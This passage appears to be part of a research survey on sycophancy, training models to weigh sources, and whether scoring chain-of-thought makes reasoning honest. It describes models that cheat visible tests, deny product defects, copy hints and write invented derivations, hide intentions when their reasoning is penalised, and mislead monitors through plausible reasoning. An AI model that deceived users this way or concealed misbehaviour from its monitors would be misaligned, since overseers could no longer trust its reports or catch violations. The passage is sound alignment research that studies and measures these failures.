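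These models are very small, and larger ones may do better. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, for instance, Gemma's deference rose steeply with the stated reliability of the source. But a model needs to consider its own confidence as well as the source's reliability. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) followed five lines of models from pretraining to release, 13 versions in all. Every base model (one with no assistant training) already deferred to claims in the prompt and ranked their sources in the same order as its later versions. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every later version. If the objection named another answer, most of the later versions gave up answers they were confident in as often as answers they were unsure of.

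Simple remedies for sycophancy don't teach models to tell misleading cues from valid ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often a model adopts a position when a user endorses it and when a source described as reliable does. The two rates rose and fell together in both frontier and open-weight models. They also moved together under system prompts meant to reduce sycophancy, even though those prompts mentioned only the user. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) raises the same concern about steering a model's activations, though it calls its steering experiments preliminary.

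### Training on good and bad persuasion

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, proposed to train both abilities together. Their method, Persuasion-Balanced Training (PBT), needs pairs of replies to the same conversation, one better than the other. To produce them, two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, discuss a trivia question:

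1. Each model answers without seeing the other's answer, which makes disagreement more likely.
2. The models take turns as persuader and listener. The persuader writes one reply that argues logically, one that appeals to emotion and one that claims expertise. The listener writes one reply under instructions to agree and one under instructions to resist.
3. Every reply starts its own branch, so the conversation grows into a tree. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.
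4. A program scores each reply $y$ by whether its answer is correct and by what it leads to:

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in \text{replies to } y} s(y').$$

Suppose one agent wrongly names Paul McCartney and the other insists on the right answer, Shirley Bassey. If the next two replies are also correct and end the conversation, the insistent reply scores 3. Giving in would score 0 unless a later reply gave the right answer. When the first agent is right and the other is wrong, the same scoring favours giving in.

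Training compares replies that share the same preceding conversation but give different answers. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better reply $y^w$ more probable relative to the worse reply $y^l$. The loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^w)}{\pi_0(y^w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^l)}{\pi_0(y^l)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from that copy. Before this stage, the model learns to imitate the better replies. Pairs that reward resistance are more common than pairs that reward acceptance, so the researchers discarded some to balance the two.

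For comparison, the researchers also trained models on only one kind of pair. The test was balanced too. In half of the conversations, the model had answered correctly and then received an argument for a wrong answer, and in the other half it had answered incorrectly and then received an argument for the right one.

| Model | Training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
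| Mistral, 7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| | Accept only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% |
| | Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
| | PBT | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| | Accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| | Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| | PBT | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| | Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
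| | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| | PBT | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resist-only training made all three models reject most corrections. It did not help the largest model keep its right answers, partly because in some runs that model learned to refuse to answer. Accept-only training did little to improve acceptance or resistance. It raised acceptance only in the largest model, by about 5 points, and lowered that model's resistance by 13 points.

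When someone replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. After resist-only training, it fell by only 0.4 points, but it started at 43.9%. A test of resistance alone would have missed that lower starting accuracy. After PBT, accuracy was 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after it.

PBT also improved how well models debated in pairs. When a 70B Llama without PBT debated the 8B version, the pair's accuracy was 8.7 points lower if the 70B model answered first, because it was then also the first to see the other's answer and often switched to it. With a PBT-trained 70B model, the order mattered much less, and average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.2%.

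These scores show less clearly what a PBT model bases its decision on. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict when the 8B Llama would switch answers, using its probabilities for its own answer and the proposed one, its general uncertainty, how confident each speaker sounded, and whether the proposed answer was correct. Only the two probabilities mattered, and together they predicted about 96% of decisions. The model switched when it gave the proposed answer a higher probability than its own.

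It thus judged the answer, and the speaker's confidence had no measurable effect. This works when the model recognises the right answer on seeing it, as people often do with trivia. If the model doesn't know enough about a question, plausibility helps little, and the model would have to consider whether the source is usually right. PBT's preferences depend on whether each answer is correct, and the training gives the model no track record for a source to learn from.

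### Labels that leave out reliability

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, focus on the source. They want a model to do three things when someone contradicts it: resist mere pressure, update on a reliable source, and reject an unreliable one. The usual training against sycophancy covers the first two. It prefers replies that hold firm when a user only insists, and replies that change the answer when the user offers testimony with reasons. A weight $w$ sets the balance:

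$$L = L_{\text{resist}} + w\,L_{\text{update}}.$$

This loss cannot teach a model to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones if the labels don't reflect the difference, because it depends only on the prompts and on which reply each label prefers. If half the sources in the training data turned out to be unreliable, the prompts and labels could stay as they are. Each possible model's loss would then be unchanged, and the same model would still minimise it.

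This argument leaves open whether a model would keep a distinction it already makes. To find out, Yang and Yeung trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with six different weights. In the test, testimony came in the same form from a source described as reliable and from one that was right half the time on two-option questions.

| Weight on updating | Accepts the reliable source | Rejects the uninformative source | Sum of these two rates | Resists pressure |
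|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| No training | 0.67 | 0.52 | 1.19 | 0.16 |
| No training, rule stated in the prompt | 0.75 | 0.57 | 1.32 | 0.23 |

Changing the weight only made the model more or less likely to follow a source, whether or not it was reliable. As acceptance of the reliable source rose from 0.00 to 0.97, rejection of the uninformative one fell from 0.85 to 0.00. For a model that followed both sources equally often, the two rates would add up to 1. Their sum was 1.19 before training and between 0.84 and 1.08 after it, so the model had some ability to tell the sources apart, and training removed it.

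Guo and colleagues produced a similar effect in a tiny Transformer trained on artificial four-option questions. One source was right about 47.5% of the time, and the other was right only at chance. At first the model gave the uninformative source almost no weight. After the researchers rewarded it equally for following either source, the uninformative one influenced its answers substantially. Training that rewards agreement regardless of the source could explain why real models give so much weight to a dog's opinion, though Guo and colleagues could not check this in those models.

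### When a source should change the answer

Yang and Yeung's remedy is to make the preferred reply depend on the source's reliability. Each of their questions has two possible answers and several independent pieces of evidence with known reliability. A piece that is right with probability $r_c$ adds $\log\frac{r_c}{1-r_c}$ to the log-odds of the answer it supports. If two pieces with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 support the same answer, its log-odds are $0.85 + 0.41 \approx 1.25$, a confidence of about 78%.

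A source then asserts the opposite answer and states that it is independently right with probability $r$. If the model's confidence in its own answer was $p$, the new log-odds of that answer are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

The model should switch if the result is negative, which happens exactly when $r > p$. A source with $r = 0.5$ subtracts 0, so it should never change the answer.

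Whether the same testimony from the same source should change a model's answer depends on how confident the model is. A source with $r = 0.75$ subtracts $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ from the answer's log-odds. If the model is 70% confident, the log-odds fall from 0.85 to −0.25, a probability of about 44%, so the model should switch. If it is 80% confident, they fall from 1.39 to 0.29, or about 57%, so it should keep its answer.

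Independence matters because, if the source had only read the same evidence as the model, its agreement or disagreement would carry less new information, and the formula would count that evidence twice.

### How well models learned the rule

In the new training pairs, the preferred response is to switch when $r > p$ and to keep the answer otherwise. Yang and Yeung combined six values of $r$, from 0.50 to 0.95, with confidence levels around 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. They also included examples of mere pressure and of sources described in words. The table gives the share of correct decisions. The switching point is the stated reliability at which the model changes its answer half the time.

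| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Correct decisions | Switching point as confidence rises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | No clear point |
| None, rule stated in the prompt | 0.72 | Rises unevenly |
| Imitation of the preferred replies | 0.50 | Does not rise |
| DPO | 0.84 | Rises |
| DPO, with switching and keeping taught on different questions | 0.80 | Rises |
| IPO, another form of preference optimisation | 0.86 | Rises |

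After DPO, the model also accepted sources described as reliable and rejected uninformative ones every time in the simpler test, and it resisted pressure alone about 74% of the time. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same approach raised the share of correct decisions from 0.60 to an average of 0.87, although one of three runs reached only 0.74.

Imitation failed even though it used the same preferred replies as preference optimisation. This may be because a reply that switches answers and one that keeps the answer are nearly identical text. Most of the training signal in imitation comes from the words they share, whereas preference optimisation rewards the model specifically for the difference.

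The overall score of 0.84 isn't enough to show that the trained model compares $r$ with $p$. If the test gives equal weight to the 24 combinations of $r$ and $p$, a model that never switched would be right in 14 of them, or 58%. A model that switched whenever $r$ was at least 0.80, whatever its own confidence, would be right in 20, or 83%.

The switching points are better evidence. Averaged over three runs, the model switched at a reliability of about 0.75 when its confidence was 0.6 and at about 0.89 when its confidence was 0.9. The model did take its own confidence into account, since a fixed cut-off would have stayed the same. But the switching point rose by only 0.14, while the rule calls for a rise of 0.30. Yang and Yeung describe the model as too cautious by roughly 0.1. More precisely, it required too much reliability before switching when its confidence was low, and about the right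 amount when its confidence was high. Interpolating between those figures gives a switching point of about 0.80 for a confidence of 0.70, so the model would probably keep its answer in the first worked example, where it should switch.

The model also did poorly on values of $r$ it had not seen (0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85), making the correct decision 66% of the time. Never switching would score about 63% if the test weights all combinations equally. The model was correct 81% of the time when the prompt gave the reliability as a percentage instead of a decimal, but only 43% of the time when the prompt described a source as correct in "about 3 of 4 comparable cases".

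### A source that misstates its own reliability

Preference training taught the model to give more weight to a source's track record than to its title. When "a senior expert" with an audited accuracy of 50% contradicted it, the model kept its answer 85% of the time, up from 44% before training. But it followed an anonymous commenter with an audited accuracy of 90% less often than it should have.

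In those prompts, the source's own testimony included the audited figure. Yang and Yeung then separated the two, so that an independent audit gave one reliability figure and the source claimed another. The trained model acted in line with the audit only 25% of the time, down from 46% before training. It had learned to act on the number in the testimony, which makes it easier for a source to fool the model by lying about its own reliability. Yang and Yeung suggest including such conflicts in the training data but haven't tested this.

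Ordinary cues rarely come with a stated reliability. A model has to estimate how reliable a colleague or website is from the subject, the source's record and its possible motives. It also has to estimate its own confidence without a list of evidence whose reliabilities it can add up. Only then can it apply the threshold rule to the two estimates. Yang and Yeung used synthetic questions and models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether this kind of training would improve the estimates themselves or work on cues in natural text.

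Neither training method was designed to improve the chain of thought. Yang and Yeung scored the answers in short structured reports, so a model could follow the threshold rule exactly without mentioning the source. PBT rewards a reply for the answer it gives and the answers it leads to. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model that claims to be persuaded has changed its belief or only says so. In one of their dialogues, a PBT model concedes that Martin Peters also scored in the 1966 World Cup final and thanks the other agent for the correction. The analysis of the 8B Llama suggests that such a model switches because it finds the new answer more plausible, regardless of what it writes about the agent who proposed it.

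## Does scoring the reasoning make it honest or only make it look honest?

The PBT model's polite concession would probably get a good score for reasoning, whether or not it explains why the model switched. Every reward for the chain of thought has this problem, because a scorer can read the text or test what happens when it changes, but can't observe the process that produced the answer. A model can raise its score by reasoning better, or by reasoning as before and writing a better-looking explanation. People who favor scoring the reasoning expect training to improve it, while those who would leave it unscored expect training to improve mainly how it looks.

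Whether scoring makes the reasoning honest or only makes it look honest depends a lot on how often the scorer accepts invented reasoning. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 only if its answer is right and the scorer accepts its reasoning. If it derives the answer correctly 60% of the time and the scorer accepts 80% of those solutions, its average reward is 0.48. The model could instead copy the professor from the first section, who is right 75% of the time, and invent a derivation. Its average reward would then be $0.75b$, where $b$ is the share of invented derivations the scorer accepts. The two strategies tie at $b = 0.64$, so training favours deriving the answer when $b$ is lower and copying when it is higher.

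The value of $b$ will also tend to rise during training, because each update reinforces the inventions that passed and discourages those that failed. A judge that was strict enough at the start may therefore be too lenient by the end.

### What reward models accept

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, tested how reward models respond to reasoning of this kind. They used GRPO to train small models on problems that contained an unobtrusive hint giving the answer. In mathematics, for instance, the question's index number was the correct answer. They called a response a shortcut if the model answered correctly with the hint but wrongly without it, or if it followed a wrong hint to the wrong answer.

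They then assembled equal numbers of faithful and shortcut responses, with right and wrong answers in each group. Two Skywork reward models from the top of a public ranking scored the responses. The researchers accepted every response that scored above a threshold, which they had set using a tenth of the data to maximize the accuracy of the accepted answers. In mathematics, the share of accepted responses that were faithful was 9.4 percentage points lower than the share that were correct. In code, the gap was 7.15 points.

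The gap between the shares of accepted responses that are correct and faithful shows that these reward models are better at recognising correct answers than faithful reasoning, which is enough to make them unsafe judges of the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models favour shortcuts, because a model that already has the answer can write a more fluent derivation, but the gap alone doesn't establish this. A reward model that accepted every correct answer regardless of the reasoning could produce the same kind of gap without preferring shortcuts. If half of the correct solutions were faithful, its accepted responses would be 100% correct and 50% faithful, a gap of 50 points.

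GPT-4o also did poorly at labeling responses as genuine or shortcut. Its F1 score, which combines the share of shortcuts it found with the share of its shortcut labels that were correct, was between 0.59 and 0.66 in mathematics and as low as 0.22 in code. If half of the responses were shortcuts, labeling every response a shortcut would score 0.67.

### An answer that comes too early

The paper's own detector ignores what the reasoning says and looks at when the model settles on its answer. After each step, a program forces the model to answer and records the probability $p_i$ of each possible next token. The model's confidence at that point is

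$$C = \sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

which is 0 if one token has all the probability and about −1.39 if four tokens are equally likely. The detector adds up the confidence over the whole chain of thought. A model that works the problem out should become confident gradually, whereas one that copies the answer is confident from the start.

For Qwen2.5-3B, a shortcut in mathematics scored higher than a faithful response about 78% of the time when the hint was an open remark from a professor, and 87% when it was the index number. In code, the figures were 64% and 77%. Asking the model how likely its partial reasoning was to succeed worked much worse. With the professor's hint in mathematics, the model rated shortcuts higher only 28% of the time. Zhang and colleagues see this as the model understating its confidence. But the model was asked to judge the quality of its partial reasoning, and an invented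 derivation may deserve a low rating.

When the detector flagged a response, the researchers added a warning to it, before the reward model scored it, that the response was probably inconsistent with the model's internal decision. This made the accepted responses 8.28% more faithful and kept their accuracy about the same. Stating a percentage chance of inconsistency helped less than the plain warning. These results show that reward models can use information about the process if someone supplies it.

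Nobody trained a model on the corrected scores. Such training would reward a model for seeming undecided until late in its reasoning, so it could learn to delay its answer, as with CIR. The warning could also be wrong on easy questions, where a model may know the answer from the start without any hint. Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging mathematics problems.

### What laboratories have done

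OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising bad thoughts in the chain of thought can lead a model to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. Later that year, OpenAI described the chain of thought as a private space where a model learns through reinforcement learning that it can think what it wants without punishment.

Keeping that space private has proved difficult. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have made the affected models substantially harder to monitor. A reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's investigation removed 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused him. Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake more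 than once. According to Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function for Claude Mythos, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI's finding suggests that some accidental exposure to scoring does not necessarily ruin the reasoning. It is weak evidence about deliberate scoring, because the reasoning would then affect the reward throughout training, giving the model much more opportunity to learn what the scorer rewards.

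Reasoning can also become less informative for other reasons. OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than its predecessors. The Stack quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra often writes shorter chains of thought that leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Astra is also much better at changing its reasoning when instructed to. When the chain ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking managed this 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

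This doesn't mean Astra routinely deceives its users. OpenAI says most of the worrying results came from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. OpenAI also saw no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning.

In a November 2026 study, OpenAI examined how training had changed from GPT-5 to Astra. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that newer models can more often solve hard tasks without writing detailed steps. OpenAI links the loss of transparency to architecture, training methods, efforts to save computation and greater capability. In September, however, it had said it was confident that architecture changes did not cause Astra's decline. Both statements can be true, since the September one covers a single model and the November one covers a series, but they leave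 the role of architecture unclear. OpenAI also cautions that a model's control over its reasoning is only indirect evidence of risk, because in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

Defenders of outcome rewards therefore can't assume that leaving the reasoning unscored will keep it informative. Their own argument from difficulty implies that this won't be enough for more capable models.

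Reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute asked GPT-6.2 Astra to check records of simulated cyber tasks for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Plausible explanations may have persuaded the monitor that some violations were acceptable, but OpenAI gives neither a cause nor the number of records. The two models are also closely related and may share blind spots. Other researchers have found tasks where reading the reasoning helps. Still, if a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor, a reward based on that monitor's verdict would reinforce misleading reasoning.

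### A reward without a judge

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) propose rewarding the chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. The reward uses no labels for good or bad behaviour and no feedback from a monitor, so training gives the model no particular monitor to evade.

The quantity they want to raise is conditional mutual information, or how much the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt already tells us. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ chains of thought $z_1, \dots, z_n$ with outputs $o_1, \dots, o_n$. The program then computes how probable the model finds each output after its own chain and after the others. If $p_{ik}$ is the probability of output $o_i$ after chain $z_k$, and $T_i$ is the length of that output in tokens, the reward is

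$$r_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\text{mean}_k\,(p_{ik})}.$$

Suppose there are four samples, and the output of one is a single token that has probability 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward is $\log(0.8/0.35) \approx 0.83$. If the token had probability 0.8 after all four chains, the reward would be 0, because the token would be equally predictable from any of them.

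The training also treats all rewards above the 75th percentile within each group as equal, so the model gains nothing more from improving chains that are already informative. A divergence budget, as Anwar and colleagues call it, limits how far the trained model's output after a given chain may drift from what the original model would have written after the same chain. Without this limit, the model could give its words private meanings that predict its output perfectly but tell a reader nothing. The budget affects only the output tokens, while the information reward affects only the reasoning.

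They tested the method on three models whose reasoning earlier training had damaged. In one case, a length penalty had cut gpt-oss-120b's median chain of thought on graduate-level science questions from 681 tokens to 230. A judge model rated each chain from 0 to 4 for how completely and legibly it explained the output, and the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Retraining recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss in ratings. Accuracy on those problems had fallen from 77.9% to 58.8% under the length penalty and rose to 64.2% after retraining. The judge had no part in the training, so these ratings are better evidence than they would be if the model had been trained on them.

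The other two models had learned to conceal misbehaviour. A Qwen2.5-7B model had been rewarded for passing visible programming tests and evading a monitor of its reasoning. It wrote code that passed those tests but failed hidden ones. The third model, another gpt-oss-120b, had been trained on documents that taught it to deny product defects to customers and then described a monitor that would punish it for reasoning about this. The table shows both models before and after retraining.

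| | Damaged model | Information reward only | With divergence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that cheats the visible tests | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Code that is correct | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on other code | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |
| Replies that deny a real defect | 55.6% | 0.0% | 24.5% |
| Denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | – | 93.1% |

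With the limit, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all programs to 17%, and undetected denials fell from about 34% of replies about defective products to 2%. These figures come from the same multiplication used for silent copying.

Much of this improvement came from better behaviour rather than franker accounts of bad behaviour. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, where a model keeps its strategy but exposes it, from replacement, where both its reasoning and its behaviour change. To test which had occurred in the programming test, they gave the damaged model the retrained model's reasoning and let it write the code. It solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12.0% when it used its own reasoning. When the retrained model continued from the damaged model's reasoning, it solved only 10.8%. The code therefore followed from the reasoning in both models, and retraining had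 mainly changed the reasoning. A chain that describes an honest solution is presumably a poor guide to code that cheats, so such mismatches receive little reward.

The results depend on how tight the limit is. At a budget of 0.4, the value used in the table, false alarms stayed rare. At 0.5 they averaged 14.9%, and the share of correct code fell to 30.4%, with large differences between runs. But removing the limit eliminated the denials in the customer-service model, where the limit had kept the model close to a checkpoint that had already learned to deceive.

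### Does it improve models that nobody damaged?

A damaged model has an earlier, better state to return to. Anwar and colleagues also trained a model they had not tampered with, a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model, on three collections of harmful requests. They then used a monitor that read the text and an activation probe to predict, from part of the model's reasoning, whether its response would be safe. The table gives the balanced accuracy of each method.

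| Test | Unsafe responses | Text monitor | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25.7% → 19.0% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 31.1% → 22.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 21.9% → 22.8% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

The text became more useful to the monitor on every test, but the probe improved nearly as much, so part of the gain may have come from the model's behaviour becoming easier to predict by any method. Similarly, Xiong and colleagues found that under outcome rewards, monitorability rose as the model's responses became less varied. However, the probe's lead over the monitor shrank by about two points on the first two tests, though it barely changed on the third. The narrower lead on those two tests would fit reasoning that reveals more of what the model has decided.

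There is weaker evidence that the answers came to depend more on the reasoning. The researchers looked for passages that, when added, changed the probability of the final answer by at least 10 points. On the science questions, the share of chains containing such a passage rose from 41.9% to 45.5% in the undamaged gpt-oss-120b, well within the margin of error. The chains had also grown from 71 sentences to 115, which gave them more chances to include one.

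The reward has limits that more training would not remove. An earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), shows that mutual information between the reasoning and the output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the monitor may fail to extract that information. The reward also doesn't require the chain of thought to explain the output. A chain of thought that only drafts the final output would earn close to the maximum, although a reader would learn nothing more from it than from the output.

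The method also can't detect a cue that sways every sample. In the example with four solutions that all end in 42, each chain predicts 42 equally well, so if the output is only that number, all four rewards are 0, including the one for the silent copy. Anwar and colleagues worked mainly with long outputs that vary between samples, such as programs and letters to customers, so the chain always had something to predict. Hint tests on multiple-choice questions would be harder for their method.

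### What each kind of score leaves open to gaming

The rewards in this debate differ in what a model would have to fake.

| What the score rests on | Examples | How a model could score well without honest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A judge's opinion of the text | Rubrics, checks against evidence, matching experts' reasons, confessions | Write what the judge finds convincing |
| A prediction from the text | CST, REMUL, mutual information | Become easy to predict, for instance by stating the answer first or following cues openly |
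| A change made to the text | CIR, CRoS | Delay the answer, or write text whose order or completeness matters for no good reason |

Of these rewards, a judge's opinion is the easiest to earn with reasoning that only looks good, but even the rubric scorer gave full marks to some unsound solutions. A separate reward for confessions reduces the incentive to fake good reasoning, but it still depends on what the grader can check.

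A score based on changing the reasoning text doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, but it can still reward meaningless text, such as the CIR model's lists of numbers.

Predictions are a safer test of honesty when they concern something outside the text. CST checks the reasoning against the model's answer without the cue, which good writing can't change. REMUL and mutual information lack this protection because they check the text against the output that came with it. However, CST protects only against influences that an experimenter can find and remove.

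### An experiment that could decide it

The published experiments mostly use different models, cues and measures, so we can't tell from them which reward makes reasoning honest. A better test would be to train copies of one model on the same problems, each with a different reward: the answer alone, a judge's score for the steps, a dependence score, CST or mutual information. Some prompts would contain a wrong cue, some a correct one and some none. At regular points in training, the researchers would remove the cues and sample again to find out whether each cue had changed the answer.

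The main measure would be silent influence, the share of all responses in which a cue changed the answer and the model didn't disclose this in its chain of thought. A judge that took no part in training would also rate how sound and candid the same chains seem. If its ratings rise and silent influence falls, the reasoning has become more honest. If the ratings rise but silent influence doesn't fall, training has only made the reasoning look more honest. Suppose cues change 30% of answers and the model discloses 40% of those cases, so silent influence is 18%. If cues later changed 60% of answers and the model disclosed 70% of those cases, it would look much more candid, but silent influence would still be 18%.

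Yu and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained one Gemma model with several dependence rewards and measured both disclosure and how often it followed hints. Their comparison would also need a judged reward and a disclosure reward. To test whether the model has learned honesty or only to mention the kinds of cue it saw in training, it would need unfamiliar cues, such as an answer hidden in a question number. The prompts should resemble ordinary use. Exame reports that OpenAI found six models voiced a suspicion of being tested in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions it analysed.

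The last stage would return every copy to ordinary outcome training, this time with some faulty rewards of the kind Anthropic used. Anwar and colleagues say they have not yet tested the effects of later training or pressure to evade monitors. If a model had learned to disclose cues only because the scorer rewarded it, it would probably stop once the scorer was gone.

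## Does a model trained to resist wrong cues still use correct ones?

Most tests of robustness use only wrong cues, so a model that ignores every cue, including correct ones, gets full marks. A model that always answers D also does well, because cues naming A, B or C never change its answer. To find out whether training has made a model selective, researchers also need to give it correct cues on questions it would otherwise get wrong.

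Gupta and colleagues tested this on the four consistency training methods described earlier (BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT). They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with each method on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. A suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B" came before each question, and the models answered with a single letter. The researchers wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 outcomes they scored matched those predictions.

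### Harmful and helpful cues

Harmful-cue following is the share of questions on which a wrong cue makes a model choose the cued option, counting only questions it answers correctly without a cue. Helpful-cue following is the share on which a correct cue makes it answer correctly, counting only questions it answers wrongly without a cue.

On new questions, all four methods made models less likely to follow harmful cues of the kind used in training. The effect was weaker for five other kinds, such as a planted earlier answer.

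| Method | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, other cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

The usual evaluation would end there, with RMCT ranked first. Gupta and colleagues also tested 400 questions with six wordings of the suggestion at four places in the prompt. In one version the suggestion named the correct option, and in another it named a wrong one. They divided the fall in helpful-cue following by the fall in harmful-cue following. They count a method as selective if harmful-cue following falls by at least 5 percentage points and this ratio is at most 0.5.

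Every method reduced correct-cue following more than wrong-cue following. The ratio of the two reductions was between 1.10 and 1.32 on Gemma and between 1.24 and 1.36 on Llama, except for Llama BCT, where it was 3.55 because that method barely reduced wrong-cue following across the four positions. At a ratio of 1.2, a model that follows wrong cues 30 points less often also follows correct ones 36 points less often. The untrained models followed correct cues more often than wrong ones, so correct-cue following had further to fall. But the ratio was still at least 0.82 for cues that came before the answer options when calculated from proportional falls or changes in log-odds.

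The two measures use different questions, which could distort the comparison. A model is probably less sure of its answers to questions it gets wrong, so any cue should sway it more on those. The researchers therefore took questions that a model answered wrongly both before and after training, and added either a correct cue or a cue naming another wrong option. Before training, the models followed each kind of cue more than half the time. Training reduced how often they followed each kind by about the same amount, with differences between −2 and +7 points.

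A model could meet the standard of 0.5 without recognising correct cues, by ignoring cues when it is sure of its answer and following them when it is unsure. This would work because harmful-cue following counts only questions the model already gets right. None of the four methods taught the models to do even this.

Gupta and colleagues predicted in advance that every method would make models follow helpful cues less often in every training run, and all of them did. They chose the ratios and the same-question comparison after seeing earlier results, so neither tested a prediction made in advance.

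### Turning down the signal

The loss in consistency training is lowest when cues have no effect. About 20% of the training cues were correct, but BCT trains the model to give its own uncued answer, which was often wrong. For Gemma, that answer contradicted 144 of the 239 correct cues, so in those cases training taught the model to reject a correct cue and keep its own mistake.

The methods' effectiveness also depended on where the cue appeared in the prompt. During training, the cue always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt instead, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of harmful-cue following in either model, and BCT made Llama follow wrong cues more than it had before training. The greater initial strength of cues near the end doesn't explain the difference. Among cues of similar initial strength, ACT removed 82% of Llama's harmful-cue following when the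 cue came before the answer options and 17% when it came after them.

RMCT's effect on Llama depended much less on the cue's position. The same seemed true of Gemma, but Gemma had come to answer D on 54% of questions without a cue, which makes it look resistant to cues for other letters. When the researchers corrected for this, RMCT removed only 18% of Gemma's harmful-cue following when the cue came just after the options, and 10% when it came at the end.

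Gupta and colleagues examined how wrong cues still influenced the trained models, using a small set of attention heads they had identified in earlier work. Some of these heads read the cued letter, and others pass its influence on to the answer. When a trained model still followed a wrong cue, the researchers reset these heads to their values on the same question without the cue. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Cues therefore still influenced answers through these heads after training.

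For ACT and AttCT, most of the change was in earlier layers. Copying the attention weights from one block of those layers into the original model reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement. These methods seem to weaken the cue before it reaches the heads. If this happens before the model compares the cue with its own answer, it would explain why correct and wrong cues lost influence together, but the experiment doesn't establish where that comparison happens.

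### Targets that take correctness into account

If the fault lies in BCT's targets, better targets might fix it. The researchers tried two kinds. One, Bayes-BCT, treats the cue as evidence from a source that is right with probability $r$. For a question with $K$ options, it samples each target from the model's uncued probabilities $p_0(a)$ after reweighting them:

$$p(a) \propto p_0(a) \times \begin{cases} r & \text{if the cue names } a \\ (1-r)/(K-1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

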